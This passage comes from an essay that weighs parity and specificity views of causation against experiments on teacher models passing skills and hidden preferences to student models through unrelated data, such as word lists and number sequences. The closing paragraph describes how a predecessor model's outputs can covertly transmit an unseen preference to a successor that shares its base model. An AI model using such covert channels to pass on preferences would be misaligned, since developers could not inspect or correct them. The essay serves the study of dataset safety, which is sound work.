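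A teacher model also passed on part of a skill. It had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task unrelated to anything in its pretraining, until its predictions explained 92 per cent of the variance. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated questions reached 38 per cent, but only when the training included the teacher's probabilities for each word. When it trained on the words alone, it learned the correct format for an answer but nothing useful about the task.

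### What the two sides gain

A defender of parity can point to the four pairings as a case where the question "how much of the trait comes from the data?" has no answer. We already know the outcome of every combination, so more experiments wouldn't help. With Dscam in the fly's brain, one could at least rank splicing above the DNA, but here the data and the starting weights have equal scores, both when each is taken alone and when the other is known. Parity as a rule of reasoning requires anyone who calls the data the real cause because it settles the outcome for a given base model to say the same of the base model for a given dataset.

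But the tie disappears if one base model is more common among the students, or if the teachers' preferences vary. Even when the two causes tie, they play different roles. The data gives the student something to imitate, and the starting weights determine what else changes when the student imitates it.

A defender of specificity can use the experiments to state fairly exactly when the data makes the difference. Among students that share the teacher's base model, with suitable settings and prompts, the data can be *the* actual difference-maker for a preference. Dubiński and colleagues provide an unusually clean example. They trained two students on answers to the same 11,000 ordinary questions, with the same starting weights, settings and random seed. The first student learned from the answers of a model they had fine-tuned to count letters, and the second from those of the original model.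 The first counted letters correctly 44.1 per cent of the time and the second 26.6 per cent, a gap that only the authorship of the answers could explain.

The theorem strengthens this reply because it gives a reason to single out students with the same starting weights as the teacher before anyone sees the results. Northcott's point about the choice of population still applies, but the boundary between matching and non-matching base models reflects how training works, regardless of who is asking.

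The defender has to accept that the same dataset can strongly affect one successor and barely affect another. If a developer trains a successor from the same base model as its predecessor, number sequences written by the predecessor could pass on a preference that nobody can see in them. If the developer pretrains the successor from scratch, the same sequences will probably have little effect, although text that openly expresses the preference could still pass it on. To judge whether a dataset is safe to use, a developer therefore needs to know what it contains, which model wrote it and which base model will be trained on it.
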